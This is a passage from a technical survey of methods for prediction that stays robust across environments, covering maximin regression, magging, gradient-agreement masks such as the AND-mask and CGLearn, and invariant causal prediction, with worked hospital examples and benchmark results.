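An analyst could instead minimize the largest squared error across the environments, which is called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). This leads to quite different models, because part of the error in each environment is noise that no model can remove. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the noisiest environment can determine the result.

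Subtracting the error of each environment's best model solves this problem. The difference is the regret, the extra error compared with that environment's own regression. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) minimizes the largest regret. When the environments have equal covariance matrices, the solution is the center of the smallest ellipsoid that encloses all the coefficient vectors.

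For scanner marks with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, the minimax-regret coefficient is the midpoint, 0.35, while the maximin effect is 0.2. If a third hospital has a coefficient of 3, the minimax-regret coefficient rises to 1.6, but the maximin effect stays at 0.2. Meinshausen and Bühlmann regard this stability as an advantage. Adding an environment cannot shrink the hull, so the nearest point either stays where it is or moves closer to the origin.

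The oxygen example shows how much the choice of objective can matter. Its covariance matrices differ across environments, so the hull theorem does not apply, but we can calculate each solution directly from its definition.

| Method | Coefficient on cloudiness | Coefficient on oxygen dose |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst squared error | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Pooled regression | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Smallest worst regret | 0.44 | 0.56 |
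| Maximin effect | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Ideal predictor | 1 | 0 |

Hospital B's grades are so noisy that even its own regression has an error of 0.8 there. The same regression has an error of only 0.64 in hospital A, so B is the worse hospital and B's regression minimizes the largest error. When measured by explained variance, A is the worse hospital, because A's regression explains a variance of 1.00 in A and 1.30 in B. The maximin effect is therefore A's regression, which is nearly ideal.

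That good result depends on how much cloudiness varies. If its variance in hospital A were 5 instead of 1, there would be more variance to explain in A, and hospital B would become the worst environment. The maximin effect would then be hospital B's regression, $(0.20, 0.80)$, but the constrained game would still end at $(0.96, 0.04)$.

Mo and colleagues object that explained variance gives zero a special status. If one hospital's coefficients are all zero, so is the maximin effect, however well the predictors work at other hospitals. They also consider two environments with coefficients of 1 and −1, where the maximin effect and the minimax-regret coefficient are both zero. If the same amount $\delta$ is added to both coefficients, the minimax-regret coefficient becomes $\delta$, as one would expect, but the maximin effect remains zero until $|\delta|$ exceeds 1.

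Shrinking toward zero helps with scanner marks, whose correct coefficient is zero. It can hurt when a predictor both influences the outcome and is confounded with it, a case that the linear model of Ahuja and colleagues excludes. Suppose such a predictor has a true coefficient of 1, and confounding adds 0.5 in one hospital and subtracts 0.5 in the other. The environment coefficients are then 1.5 and 0.5. The maximin effect is 0.5, while minimizing the worst regret gives the correct value of 1.

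### Magging

Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Magging*, describe a simple way to estimate the maximin effect. The name is short for maximin aggregating, and the method has two steps:

1. Fit a regression in each environment separately.
2. Find the weights, none negative and with a sum of 1, for which the weighted average of the regressions has predictions with the smallest variance.

The second step is a quadratic program with one unknown per environment, which takes a few lines of code in the statistical language R. For two hospitals there is even a formula. Let $\Gamma_{AB} = w_A^{*\top}\Sigma w_B^*$, and define $\Gamma_{AA}$ and $\Gamma_{BB}$ in the same way. The weight on hospital A is

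$$\frac{\Gamma_{BB} - \Gamma_{AB}}{\Gamma_{AA} + \Gamma_{BB} - 2\Gamma_{AB}}$$

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result lies outside that range. In the example with three predictors, $\Gamma_{AA} = 1.34$, $\Gamma_{BB} = 1.37$ and $\Gamma_{AB} = 0.77$, so the weight on hospital A is $0.60/1.17 \approx 0.51$.

Averaging fixes the weights in advance. Stacking, another common method, chooses them to fit the outcome as well as possible, so a strong relation in a few environments can dominate. Magging chooses weights that make the coefficients cancel as much as possible, and only effects common to all the environments are certain to remain. Bühlmann and Meinshausen simulated 50 recordings that shared a signal made of two frequencies. Each recording also contained noise and seven other frequencies chosen at random from 100. The average of the 50 estimates looked little like the shared signal, while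 magging recovered it quite closely.

Magging can miss the model with the smallest worst-case error if the distribution of the predictors differs between environments. Freni and colleagues proved that this model is then generally not a weighted average of the environments' models. They modified random forests, which average many decision trees, to minimize the worst-case error directly. In a simulation with three environments, the squared distance from the function with the smallest worst-case error was 2.25 for their method, 4.48 for magging with random forests and 6.97 for an ordinary random forest.

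### How much data it takes

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also bounded the error from limited data when the analyst knows which environment each observation comes from. Suppose there are $n$ observations, divided equally between $G$ environments. Their estimator's smallest explained variance falls short of the best possible value by at most a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/G}}$$

The multiple grows with the size of the coefficients and the noise, but only slowly with the number of predictors. The bound depends on the sample size per environment, so dividing the same data among four times as many hospitals roughly doubles it.

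The bound is more informative about the convergence rate than about the size of actual errors. For example, with 60 predictors between −1 and 1, coefficients whose magnitudes sum to at most 1, noise with variance 1, and three hospitals with 10,000 patients each, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.47. That is large, because no model could explain a variance of more than 1 in this case.

### Exchange rates and company reports

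In their main illustration, Meinshausen and Bühlmann predicted the change in the euro–dollar exchange rate over the next minute. The 60 predictors were the price changes of 12 financial instruments in each of the previous five minutes. They fitted the models to the first two thirds of about ten years of data, more than half a million observations, and tested them on the rest.

Pooled regression predicted very well at the start of the training period, then less and less well, and much worse in the test period. Maximin regression used three consecutive blocks of the training period, equal in length, as its environments. It did not predict as well early on, but its accuracy was much steadier and about the same in the test period as in training. The pooled model had learned relations that were strong in the early years and later disappeared.

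A second application predicted how much a company's share price would fluctuate in the year after its annual report, from the frequencies of up to 4.3 million words and word pairs. The models were trained on 3,000 reports and tested on about 16,000. Maximin and pooled regression had similar average accuracy, but maximin's accuracy varied less between groups of reports. Both applications tested predictions on real data that was later or unseen, and the constrained game has not yet been tested this way. However, they only test whether predictions are steady, because the true coefficients are unknown in both cases.

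### Confidence intervals

Sampling noise biases the estimated maximin effect toward zero, as it does with the conservative rule, so an analyst needs to know how uncertain the estimate is.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and Bühlmann derived the first confidence regions for maximin effects in *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2018). The regions rely on the estimate being approximately normal. In simulations that met their assumptions, the 95% regions for three predictors contained the true vector in 92% of samples with 100 observations per environment and in 95% with 500. With 80 predictors, the regions contained the true vector in only 50% of samples with 500 observations and in 92% with 4,000.

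The assumptions behind the regions fail when all environments have the same coefficients. The regions were then far too wide and nearly always contained the true vector, except in very small samples. With 80 predictors and 100 observations per environment, the bias toward zero was so large that the regions never contained the true vector.

Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, traced the difficulty to the weights. When the best weight on a hospital is close to 0 or 1, the estimated weight often equals that limit exactly, so it is not normally distributed. When two hospitals have nearly the same coefficients, the formula for the weight has a denominator close to zero, and a small error in the denominator can change the weight a lot. Guo's simulations showed that common resampling methods, including the bootstrap, do not solve either problem.

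His solution is to draw many sets of weights, 500 by default, from a region around the estimated ones, and to compute a confidence interval for each set as if its weights were correct. The final interval is the union of these intervals. With enough draws, at least one set is almost certain to be very close to the true weights, so the union contains the true effect at least as often as the stated confidence level requires. The width of the union still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

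Guo also adapted the maximin effect to a new hospital where the patients' predictors are known but their grades are not yet known. The method uses the covariance matrix of the new hospital's predictors to measure distance from the origin. In the example with three predictors, suppose the third has a variance of 4 in the new hospital. An error in its coefficient then adds more to the prediction error, and the maximin effect moves from $(1, 0.21, 0.14)$ to $(1, 0.27, 0.05)$.

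The same two problems arise in classification. In *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to outcomes with several categories, such as different diagnoses. The solution here has no nearest-point formula, so they compute it with an iterative algorithm and build confidence intervals from random perturbations.

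### Worst-case prediction and causes

Guo interprets a nonzero maximin effect as a sign that a predictor's coefficient is consistently positive or consistently negative, and suggests that such an effect might have a causal meaning. In data on yeast growing in different media, he found one for the gene KRE33. Other genetic variants had a clear effect in one medium but no significant maximin effect.

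This interpretation holds in only one direction. If a coefficient has the same sign in every environment, every weighted average of its values has that sign too. But a coefficient whose sign varies can still have a nonzero maximin effect. In the three-predictor example, both spurious predictors have coefficients with conflicting signs, yet their maximin effects are 0.21 and 0.14. With enough data, a test would find both effects significantly different from zero.

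Maximin regression is not designed to separate causes from other predictors. It keeps the full weight on a chest tube that has the same coefficient in every hospital, and it puts a weight of 0.2 on scanner marks with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2. The weight on scanner marks worsens predictions in a new hospital where their coefficient is −0.5.

The guarantee does not cover such a hospital, because a coefficient of −0.5 is not a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.2. Freni and colleagues showed that minimizing the largest squared error, the largest regret or the largest negative explained variance protects against any mixture of the training environments, such as a region where some patients resemble those of hospital A and the rest resemble those of hospital B. If the predictors have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantees for explained variance and regret also cover new hospitals whose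 regression coefficients are a weighted average of those in the training hospitals.

In return, these methods need much weaker assumptions. Freni and colleagues assume neither a causal structure nor a set of predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. Methods that aim to find causal predictors need at least one of these assumptions, and analysts can rarely verify either. The maximin guarantee holds even when every coefficient varies or no predictor causes the outcome.

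Some evidence suggests that worst-case objectives also help outside the training environments. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) applies them to principal component analysis, using data from FLUXNET, a network of sites that measure the exchange of carbon and water between land and atmosphere. The researchers chose components using some regions of the world and tested them on the others, with 20 random splits. In 16 splits, components based on a scaled version of regret explained a larger share of the variance in the worst test region than components from the pooled data did. The median gain was 0.07. These components summarize the measurements without predicting an outcome, so the result supports the worst-case approach in general more than maximin regression in particular.

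## Sign agreement in neural network training

The conservative rule compares a predictor's coefficient in one hospital with its coefficient in another. A deep network has no such coefficients. Its weights connect layers of artificial neurons, and a weight in the same position can have different roles in two separately trained networks. In hospital A's network, the first neuron of a layer may respond to cloudiness and the second to scanner marks, while in hospital B's network the order is reversed. If the weights from these two neurons to the grade are (2, 0) in A and (0, 2) in B, the networks make identical predictions, but applying the conservative rule to each weight would return (0, 0).

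Researchers get around this by training one network on all the environments and comparing gradients. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the error rises when that weight increases, and training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. Because the environments share a network, a given weight has the same role in each of them. If its gradients have the same sign everywhere, one small change to the weight can lower the error in every environment, but if the signs conflict, any small change lowers the error in some environments and raises it in others.

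### The AND-mask

Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, turned this comparison into a training method, the AND-mask. With $r$ environments and a threshold $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g_{e,j}$ of every weight $j$ in each environment $e$ separately.
2. For each weight, add up the signs of its gradients, counting +1 or −1 per environment.
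3. Average the gradients over the environments, as in ordinary training.
4. Keep the average for weight $j$ if $\left|\sum_e \mathrm{sign}(g_{e,j})\right| \ge \kappa r$, and replace it with zero otherwise.

With five hospitals and $\kappa = 0.6$, the sum of signs must be at least 3 in magnitude, so at least four hospitals must agree. The table shows one update with a step size of 0.1.

| Gradients in five hospitals | Sum of signs | Average | Change in ordinary training | Change with the AND-mask |
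|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, −3, −2, −2 | −5 | −2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| −4, −3, −3, −1, 1 | −3 | −2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| −6, −5, −1, 1, 1 | −1 | −2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Ordinary training treats the three weights alike because their average gradients are equal. With $\kappa = 1$, the mask would also block the weight in the second row.

The AND-mask takes its name from logic. Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical OR, since one large gradient is enough to make the average large. A geometric mean is more like an AND, because it is large only if all its factors are. For gradients of 1 and 0.01, the average is 0.505 and the geometric mean is 0.1. They show that when each environment's error is a simple bowl and the bowls share a minimum, the geometric mean slows training in directions where the bowls differ in steepness.

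The geometric mean is awkward in practice because it is undefined when signs conflict, and a single zero stops all movement. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale each weight's gradient, which removes most of the difference in size between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. Zeros survive this rescaling, so the AND-mask keeps only the zeros and uses the ordinary average elsewhere.

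The mask removes noise well when there are many environments. If gradients are purely random, the squared length of the average gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/r$ without the mask and exponentially with it, where $r$ is the number of environments. If all signs must agree, a random gradient component passes with probability $2^{1-r}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten environments but 1 in 2 for two.

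Parascandolo and colleagues also proved that masked training eventually reaches a point where the masked gradient is close to zero. This is a weak guarantee, because the masked gradient is also zero wherever the mask blocks every weight, even if the error is large.

### Masked training of a linear model

In a linear model, a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others may have coefficients $a$ and $b$ in two hospitals. Each hospital's gradient pushes the predictor's weight toward that hospital's coefficient. While the weight is outside the interval between $a$ and $b$, both gradients push it in the same direction and the mask lets the update through. Once the weight is inside the interval, the gradients have opposite signs and the mask blocks the update. With small steps, masked training therefore leaves the weight at the point of the interval nearest its starting value.

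The conservative rule picks the point nearest zero, so the two methods agree if training starts at zero. Otherwise they can differ.

| Starting weight | Final weight, coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 | Final weight, coefficients 0.5 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.2 | −0.25 |

A blocked weight keeps its current value, so the mask can prevent a network from learning a spurious relation but cannot remove one that its weights already encode. The starting weights can already encode such a relation, because a deep network cannot start with all its weights at zero (the neurons in a layer would then stay identical), and many networks start from weights trained on other data.

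Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can fix this. Applied after the mask, it shrinks a blocked weight toward zero until the hospitals' gradients agree again. In the linear example with weak decay, training from any starting value in the table ends close to the conservative rule's result. Parascandolo and colleagues found that applying weight decay separately, after the mask, improved results in one of their experiments, and that penalties on large weights gave the most robust results in another.

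With more than two hospitals, masked training from zero gives the strict rule if all of them must agree. Lowering the threshold does not give the rules that discard the extreme coefficients, because masked training still averages over all hospitals, including those that disagree. Suppose a stable predictor has coefficients of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, where the 0 comes from a hospital with corrupted data. If four of the five hospitals must agree, the weight rises from zero and settles at the pooled value of 1.6. Discarding the largest and smallest coefficients would give 2.

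Correlated predictors make the path of training matter even more. In the oxygen example, the ideal coefficients on cloudiness and dose are (1, 0), and the constrained game ends at (0.96, 0.04). Masked training from zero ends at about (0.56, 0.44). Early on, when cloudiness still has little weight, a higher weight on the dose lowers the error in both hospitals. By the time hospital A's gradient for the dose changes sign, the dose's weight has reached 0.44, and the mask freezes it there. An optimizer that moved both weights at the same speed would end at (0.66, 0.34). If masked training started from the pooled solution, the weights would not move.

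Small batches add another source of error because noise can give conflicting gradients the same sign. Suppose the coefficients on scanner marks are 0.5 and −0.25 in two hospitals, the marks have variance 1, and the weight is at zero, where it should stay. If the noise in each hospital's gradient has a standard deviation of 0.5, the signs agree in about 37% of batches. About 70% of the resulting updates raise the weight, so it drifts away from zero.

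### Spirals, random labels and a platform game

Parascandolo and colleagues first tested the AND-mask on artificial data with two classes. Two inputs give each example's position on one of two intertwined spirals. The spiral identifies the class in every environment but is hard to learn. The other 32 inputs are a shortcut. Each environment has its own random pattern for one class and the reverse pattern for the other. A straight boundary on the shortcut inputs separates the classes perfectly even when 32 environments are pooled, but it is useless on the test data, where those inputs are random.

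The AND-mask was the only method to reach perfect test accuracy. Networks with standard regularization did no better than guessing, and ordinary training first succeeded at 1,024 environments.

The method of choosing training settings affects this comparison. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) repeated the spirals test with 16 environments. When they chose settings using data from the training environments, the AND-mask scored 88.0% and ordinary training 45.8%. When they used test data instead, the AND-mask scored 97.3% and ordinary training 94.2%. Ordinary training can therefore learn the spirals with the right settings, but researchers can't identify those settings from the training data.

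In other experiments, Parascandolo and colleagues treated every example as its own environment. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network memorized random labels. Even a low agreement threshold prevented this, while networks trained on the correct labels still learned and generalized. When 25% of the labels were wrong, the masked network mostly predicted the true classes of the mislabeled pictures. Its test accuracy kept improving slowly, whereas the ordinary network's peaked early and then fell.

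They also trained networks to imitate a skilled player of CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The training data came from 64 levels and the test data from 2,000 others. This version compared the signs of gradients as training moved from level to level, which made it faster. The ten best masked networks had a lower test error than the ten best ordinary ones. The best five used thresholds between 0.36 and 0.47, far below the level that requires full agreement.

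Memorized labels differ from one example to the next, so these two experiments mainly test whether the mask prevents memorization. A shortcut shared by most examples is harder to detect. Parascandolo and colleagues argue that if grass appears in only 80% of cow pictures, a strict comparison of individual pictures is enough to reject it. They concede that this comparison could also reject the cow itself if some pictures labeled "cow" contain no cow.

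### Gradient surgery

*Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (Mansilla et al., 2021) tests two similar rules on photographs and drawings. Agr-Sum adds up a weight's gradients if all their signs agree and uses zero otherwise. It is the same as the AND-mask with full agreement, except that it sums the gradients instead of averaging them. Agr-Rand replaces conflicting gradients with a random number, so that no weight stays frozen throughout training. The random numbers have mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the average magnitude of the combined gradients for weights whose signs agree.

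| Gradients in three environments | Ordinary sum | Agr-Sum | Agr-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −0.1, −0.3, −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | random, standard deviation 0.7 |

With a step size of 0.1, Agr-Sum changes the three weights by −0.09, 0.05 and 0.

Each experiment trained AlexNet, a relatively simple image network, on three environments and tested it on a fourth, with 20 runs per combination. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home has a similar mix of styles. VLCS contains only photographs, from four collections.

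| Average test accuracy | Ordinary training | Agr-Sum | Agr-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 63.9% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Office-Home | 44.7% | 46.1% | 46.0% |
| VLCS | 70.7% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

The gains were largest where ordinary training did badly. On cartoons, for example, Agr-Sum raised accuracy from 57.8% to 61.5%. To check whether any masking would have the same effect, Mansilla and colleagues also compared gradients from three batches of a single environment. For three of the four PACS environments, accuracy was higher when the batches came from different environments, so comparing environments seems to contribute to the gains.

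### CGLearn

Sign agreement cannot exclude scanner marks with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, because their weight ends between 0.2 and 0.5 wherever it starts. Chowdhury and Terejanu (2024), in *CGLearn*, use a stricter test that also considers size. They update a weight only if

$$\frac{|\text{mean of its gradients}|}{\text{standard deviation of its gradients}} \ge C$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the environments. Suppose the gradients for cloudiness are −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8 in three hospitals, and those for scanner marks are −2.0, −0.8 and −0.2. Both have a mean of −1, but the ratio is 6.1 for cloudiness and 1.3 for the marks. With $C = 4$ and a step size of 0.1, the weight on cloudiness rises by 0.1 and the weight on the marks stays the same. The AND-mask would update both.

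For two hospitals, $C = 1$ is equivalent to requiring that the signs agree. A higher threshold stops a weight before it reaches the interval between the two coefficients. If the marks are uncorrelated with the other predictors and have the same variance in both hospitals, their weight moves from zero to $0.35 - 0.15C$, or stays at zero if $C$ is above 2.3. The penalized form of maximin regression gives the same coefficients when $\rho = C$. As in that method, a high threshold also shrinks stable coefficients. For example, with estimates of 2.03 and 1.98 for cloudiness and $C = 64$, the highest value that Chowdhury and Terejanu tried, the weight would end at 0.41.

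In simulations with linear models and three environments, CGLearn had lower errors than pooled regression and invariant risk minimization in most settings. It was also applied to a single environment split into batches. These batches differ only by sampling noise, which gives no information about spurious relations. The error for the non-causal predictors was higher than with ordinary regression in three of eight settings.

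The neural network version ignores signs and compares only the lengths of each input's first-layer gradient vectors across environments. Two environments with exactly opposite gradients have equal lengths, so the method treats them as perfectly consistent. It still had a lower test error than ordinary training when predicting Boston housing prices (5.49 against 6.43). Chowdhury and Terejanu created the environments for that test by using an algorithm to cluster similar cases, so the result may have more to do with covariate shift than with spurious predictors.

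CGLearn did poorly on Colored MNIST, a dataset with a known spurious feature. The color of a handwritten digit predicts its class in both training environments, but the relation reverses in the test data. Color was consistent enough in training to pass CGLearn's consistency check, and the method scored 29.1% on the test data, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training and 66.9% for invariant risk minimization.

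### The linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, compared the AND-mask with invariance methods on small linear problems. Each has five stable and five spurious predictors and, in the main comparison, three environments with 10,000 samples each. The test data contain the spurious predictors in shuffled order, so a model does best if it ignores them. There are three basic problems:

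- Causes and effects: a regression in which the spurious predictors are effects of the outcome.
- Cows and camels: a classification in which the animal determines the class but has only a hundredth of the background's scale, so a model needs large weights to use it.
- Small margin: a classification in which the stable predictors separate the classes imperfectly, while the spurious ones separate them well but differently in each environment.

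Each problem also has a rotated version, which mixes the ten predictors together in the same way in every environment. The table shows the published errors averaged over the three environments. The oracle is a model trained on data whose spurious predictors are already shuffled.

| Problem | AND-mask | Invariant risk minimization | Pooled training | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (squared error) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
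| The same, rotated | 11.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| Cows and camels (share wrong) | 44% | 45% | 42% | 0% |
| The same, rotated | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin (share wrong) | 34% | 49% | 48% | 0% |
| The same, rotated | 47% | 49% | 48% | 0% |

On the causes and effects problem, the AND-mask nearly matched the oracle. It did much better there than in the calculation with the oxygen dose, but the two problems and their optimizers differ in too many ways to say why. No method solved the cows and camels problem.

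The small-margin problem shows how much the mask depends on the choice of columns. The AND-mask did best of the trained methods on the original predictors, but rotating them removed almost all of its advantage. With six or more environments, both the AND-mask and invariant risk minimization came close to the oracle before rotation. Invariant risk minimization did equally well after rotation, but the AND-mask failed. The conservative rule has the same weakness when columns mix stable and spurious quantities.

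Aubin and colleagues also tested a method that penalizes the variance of the gradients between environments, and it did worse than pooled training on the causes-and-effects problem. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) reports tests of the same method but omits this problem because the distribution of the outcome given the stable predictors changes between the problem's environments.

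### Larger networks

If the mask requires full agreement, many of a network's weights may not update. Shahtalebi and colleagues call regions where this happens dead zones. In their experiments on the spirals, the AND-mask escaped these zones largely through momentum, the part of an optimizer that continues earlier movements. Its accuracy depended strongly on the momentum setting and also varied with the starting weights and with noise in the data. They also note that masking provides no criterion for when to stop training, since the error may still be large when no useful directions remain.

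Their own method, the SAND-mask, replaces the yes-or-no decision with a gradual weight that also depends on the sizes of the gradients. On seven image datasets, with settings chosen on the training environments, it averaged 64.6% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the AND-mask and 66.6% for ordinary training. On PACS, the AND-mask scored 84.4% and ordinary training 85.5%, while Agr-Sum gained two points with AlexNet. The SAND-mask comparison used ResNet-50, a much deeper network, so the benefit may not carry over to deeper networks.

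*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (Ballas and Diou, 2025) uses gradient agreement to choose a better starting point. Early in training, the method repeatedly adds small random changes to the weights and keeps a change if it makes the environments' gradients more similar without a large increase in error. After about 100 steps, normal training resumes. Across five image benchmarks, accuracy averaged 66.3%, against 63.9% for ordinary training and 62.0% for the AND-mask. The AND-mask figures match those in the SAND-mask paper. The search worked best early in training, which fits the linear example, where the starting point determines which solution training reaches, although this method doesn't block any later updates.

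The most favorable recent evidence comes from language models. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model on a larger model's written reasoning. They used a language model to rewrite each problem for mathematics, medicine, law and science with the same logical structure, and treated the four subjects as environments. Their method multiplies each average gradient by $\exp(-V/2)$, where $V$ is the variance of the gradients across subjects.

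Training on rewritten problems with a gradual mask raised accuracy outside the training distribution by 13.2 points over ordinary training on three reasoning benchmarks. Most of the gain came from the rewritten problems, which added about 9 points without any mask. The gradual mask added 4.1 points, and a binary AND-mask added about half as much. Several differences are identical to a tenth of a point on all three benchmarks, which is unusual, and the comparison doesn't include a measure of variation between runs.

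Cheng and colleagues also found that the choice of parameters matters when masking gradients in a language model. To save memory, they stored each change to a weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. Their method reconstructs the gradient of the full matrix before masking it. Masking the gradients of the two small matrices directly lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, slightly more than leaving out the mask did.

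## Selecting predictors by testing for invariance

Comparing whole sets of predictors can exclude scanner marks with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2, which comparing the signs of individual coefficients cannot do because both are positive. Suppose cloudiness alone predicts the grade in exactly the same way in both hospitals, but cloudiness and scanner marks together do not. An analyst who believes the true relation is the same everywhere can then drop the marks.

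### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). They assume that some set $S$ of predictors satisfies

$$Y_e = \mu + \gamma^\top X_{e,S} + u_e$$

in every environment $e$, with the same intercept $\mu$ and the same coefficients $\gamma$. The unexplained part $u_e$ must be independent of the predictors in $S$ and have the same distribution everywhere. The predictors themselves may change in any way, and the analyst does not need to know what changed.

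Peters and colleagues proved that in a linear causal model, the direct causes of the outcome form an invariant set of predictors, provided that no environment interferes with the outcome itself. A set that omits a direct cause, or replaces one with an indirect cause, may not be invariant.

ICP goes through every subset of the predictors, including the empty one:

1. Fit one regression to the pooled data, using only the predictors in the subset.
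2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and the same variance in every environment.
3. Keep the subset unless a test rejects it.
4. After the last subset, select the predictors that belong to every remaining subset.

With a 5% error rate, ICP has at least a 95% probability of selecting only members of the true set. The true set is one of the subsets tested, and a valid test rejects it at most 5% of the time. When the test doesn't reject it, the final selection lies inside it, regardless of which other subsets are rejected. ICP therefore needs no correction for the number of subsets, even though ten predictors have 1,024.

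The guarantee covers false selections only. An empty selection satisfies it too.

### An example with same-sign spurious coefficients

Let cloudiness $X_1$ have a true coefficient of 1, and let frailty $H$ affect the grade equally in both hospitals:

$$Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = H + \zeta_e$$

All the terms on the right are independent, and $H$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance 1. Cloudiness has variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B. The noise $\zeta_e$ in the scanner marks also has variance 1 in A and 4 in B, because hospital B's scanners leave less regular marks. The coefficient on the marks is then $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ in A and $1/(1+4) = 0.2$ in B.

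The conservative rule gives $(1, 0.2)$, and pooled regression with equal shares gives $(1, 0.29)$. The table shows the results of fitting every possible set of predictors at each hospital.

| Predictors | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3 | 6 |
| Cloudiness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Scanner marks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
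| Both | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Only the regression on cloudiness is the same in both hospitals. With enough data, ICP rejects the other three sets and selects cloudiness, and a regression on cloudiness alone gives the ideal predictor, $(1, 0)$.

ICP can reach this answer without rejecting {cloudiness, marks}, because cloudiness is the only predictor that set shares with {cloudiness}. But it must reject the two sets without cloudiness, {marks} and the empty set. The empty set is harder to reject. If the data are normally distributed, a test of equal variances at the 5% level needs about 65 patients per hospital to have an 80% chance of rejecting it.

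A method that looks for the largest invariant set must also reject the last row, and the sample size this requires depends heavily on the test. The residuals of the pooled regression on both predictors have variances of 1.59 and 1.84. Detecting that difference with the same probability takes about 1,500 patients per hospital, while comparing the coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 directly takes about 100.

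### Why ICP often selects nothing

In the example, ICP succeeds because cloudiness varies more in hospital B. If cloudiness had variance 1 in both hospitals, the grades would have variance 3 in both, and the empty set would be invariant. The empty set contains no predictors, so ICP would select none, however many patients each hospital had. If the variances of cloudiness were 1 and 1.2, ICP would need about 7,500 patients per hospital to reject the empty set. The conservative rule does not need the variance of the stable predictors to differ between hospitals.

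*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* describes an empty selection as the usual result when the environments differ too little. One reason is that several sets can be invariant. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, give an example with two direct causes, $X_1$ and $X_3$. Another predictor, $X_2$, influences $X_3$ in the same way in every environment and can replace it, so {$X_1$, $X_3$} and {$X_1$, $X_2$} are both invariant. ICP selects only $X_1$, the only predictor in both sets. That selection is correct, but $X_1$ alone is not an invariant set, so it is a poor basis for a prediction model.

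ICP's tests can also miss a change in a coefficient, as another of their examples shows. Suppose the image software reports a second, cruder measure of cloudiness, equal to the real cloudiness plus noise. Cloudiness has variance 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital B, while the noise has variance 4 in A and 1 in B. A regression on the crude measure alone gives it a coefficient of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. The pooled coefficient is 0.5, and the pooled residuals happen to have the same distribution in both hospitals, so ICP keeps the set containing only the crude measure. It also keeps the set containing only the real measure, and because the two sets share no predictor, it selects nothing.

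### The condition of equal noise

The scanner marks also had coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2 in earlier examples, but there the reason was that frailty affected the grade with a strength of 1 in hospital A and 0.4 in hospital B. Frailty then adds a variance of 1 to the grades in A and 0.16 in B, so even the regression on cloudiness alone has unequal residual variances, 2 and 1.16 if $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. With enough data, ICP rejects the correct set, which contains only cloudiness, along with the others and selects nothing, although the coefficient on cloudiness is the same in both hospitals.

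This condition explains ICP's uneven results in the simulations of Ahuja and colleagues. With 1,000 samples and no confounders, ICP was nearly perfect when only the noise in the spurious predictors varied across environments. When the outcome noise varied instead, the residual variances for the correct set differed by a factor of 100, and ICP selected nothing. The paper calls this second setting homoskedastic, which means equal noise, but only the predictors had equal noise.

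Selecting no predictors is a safe failure, but ICP sometimes failed in a worse way. In the same setting, it scored about 7.9 with 100 or 250 samples, worse than a model with all its coefficients at zero, so it must have put considerable weight on spurious predictors. The coverage guarantee does not apply here because its assumption is false.

When confounders were present and the predictor noise varied, ICP's mean score was 2.50, with a published spread of 0.79. If the spread is a standard error, five perfect scores and five empty selections in ten trials would give exactly these numbers. The confounders' variance also differed between the environments, making the outcome noisier in one of them. This may explain the failures, but it does not explain why ICP succeeded in the other trials.

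### Penalizing sets that are not invariant

Environment-invariant linear least squares (EILLS), the method that Fan and colleagues proposed, does not need equal noise. It minimizes the average squared error over the environments plus a penalty:

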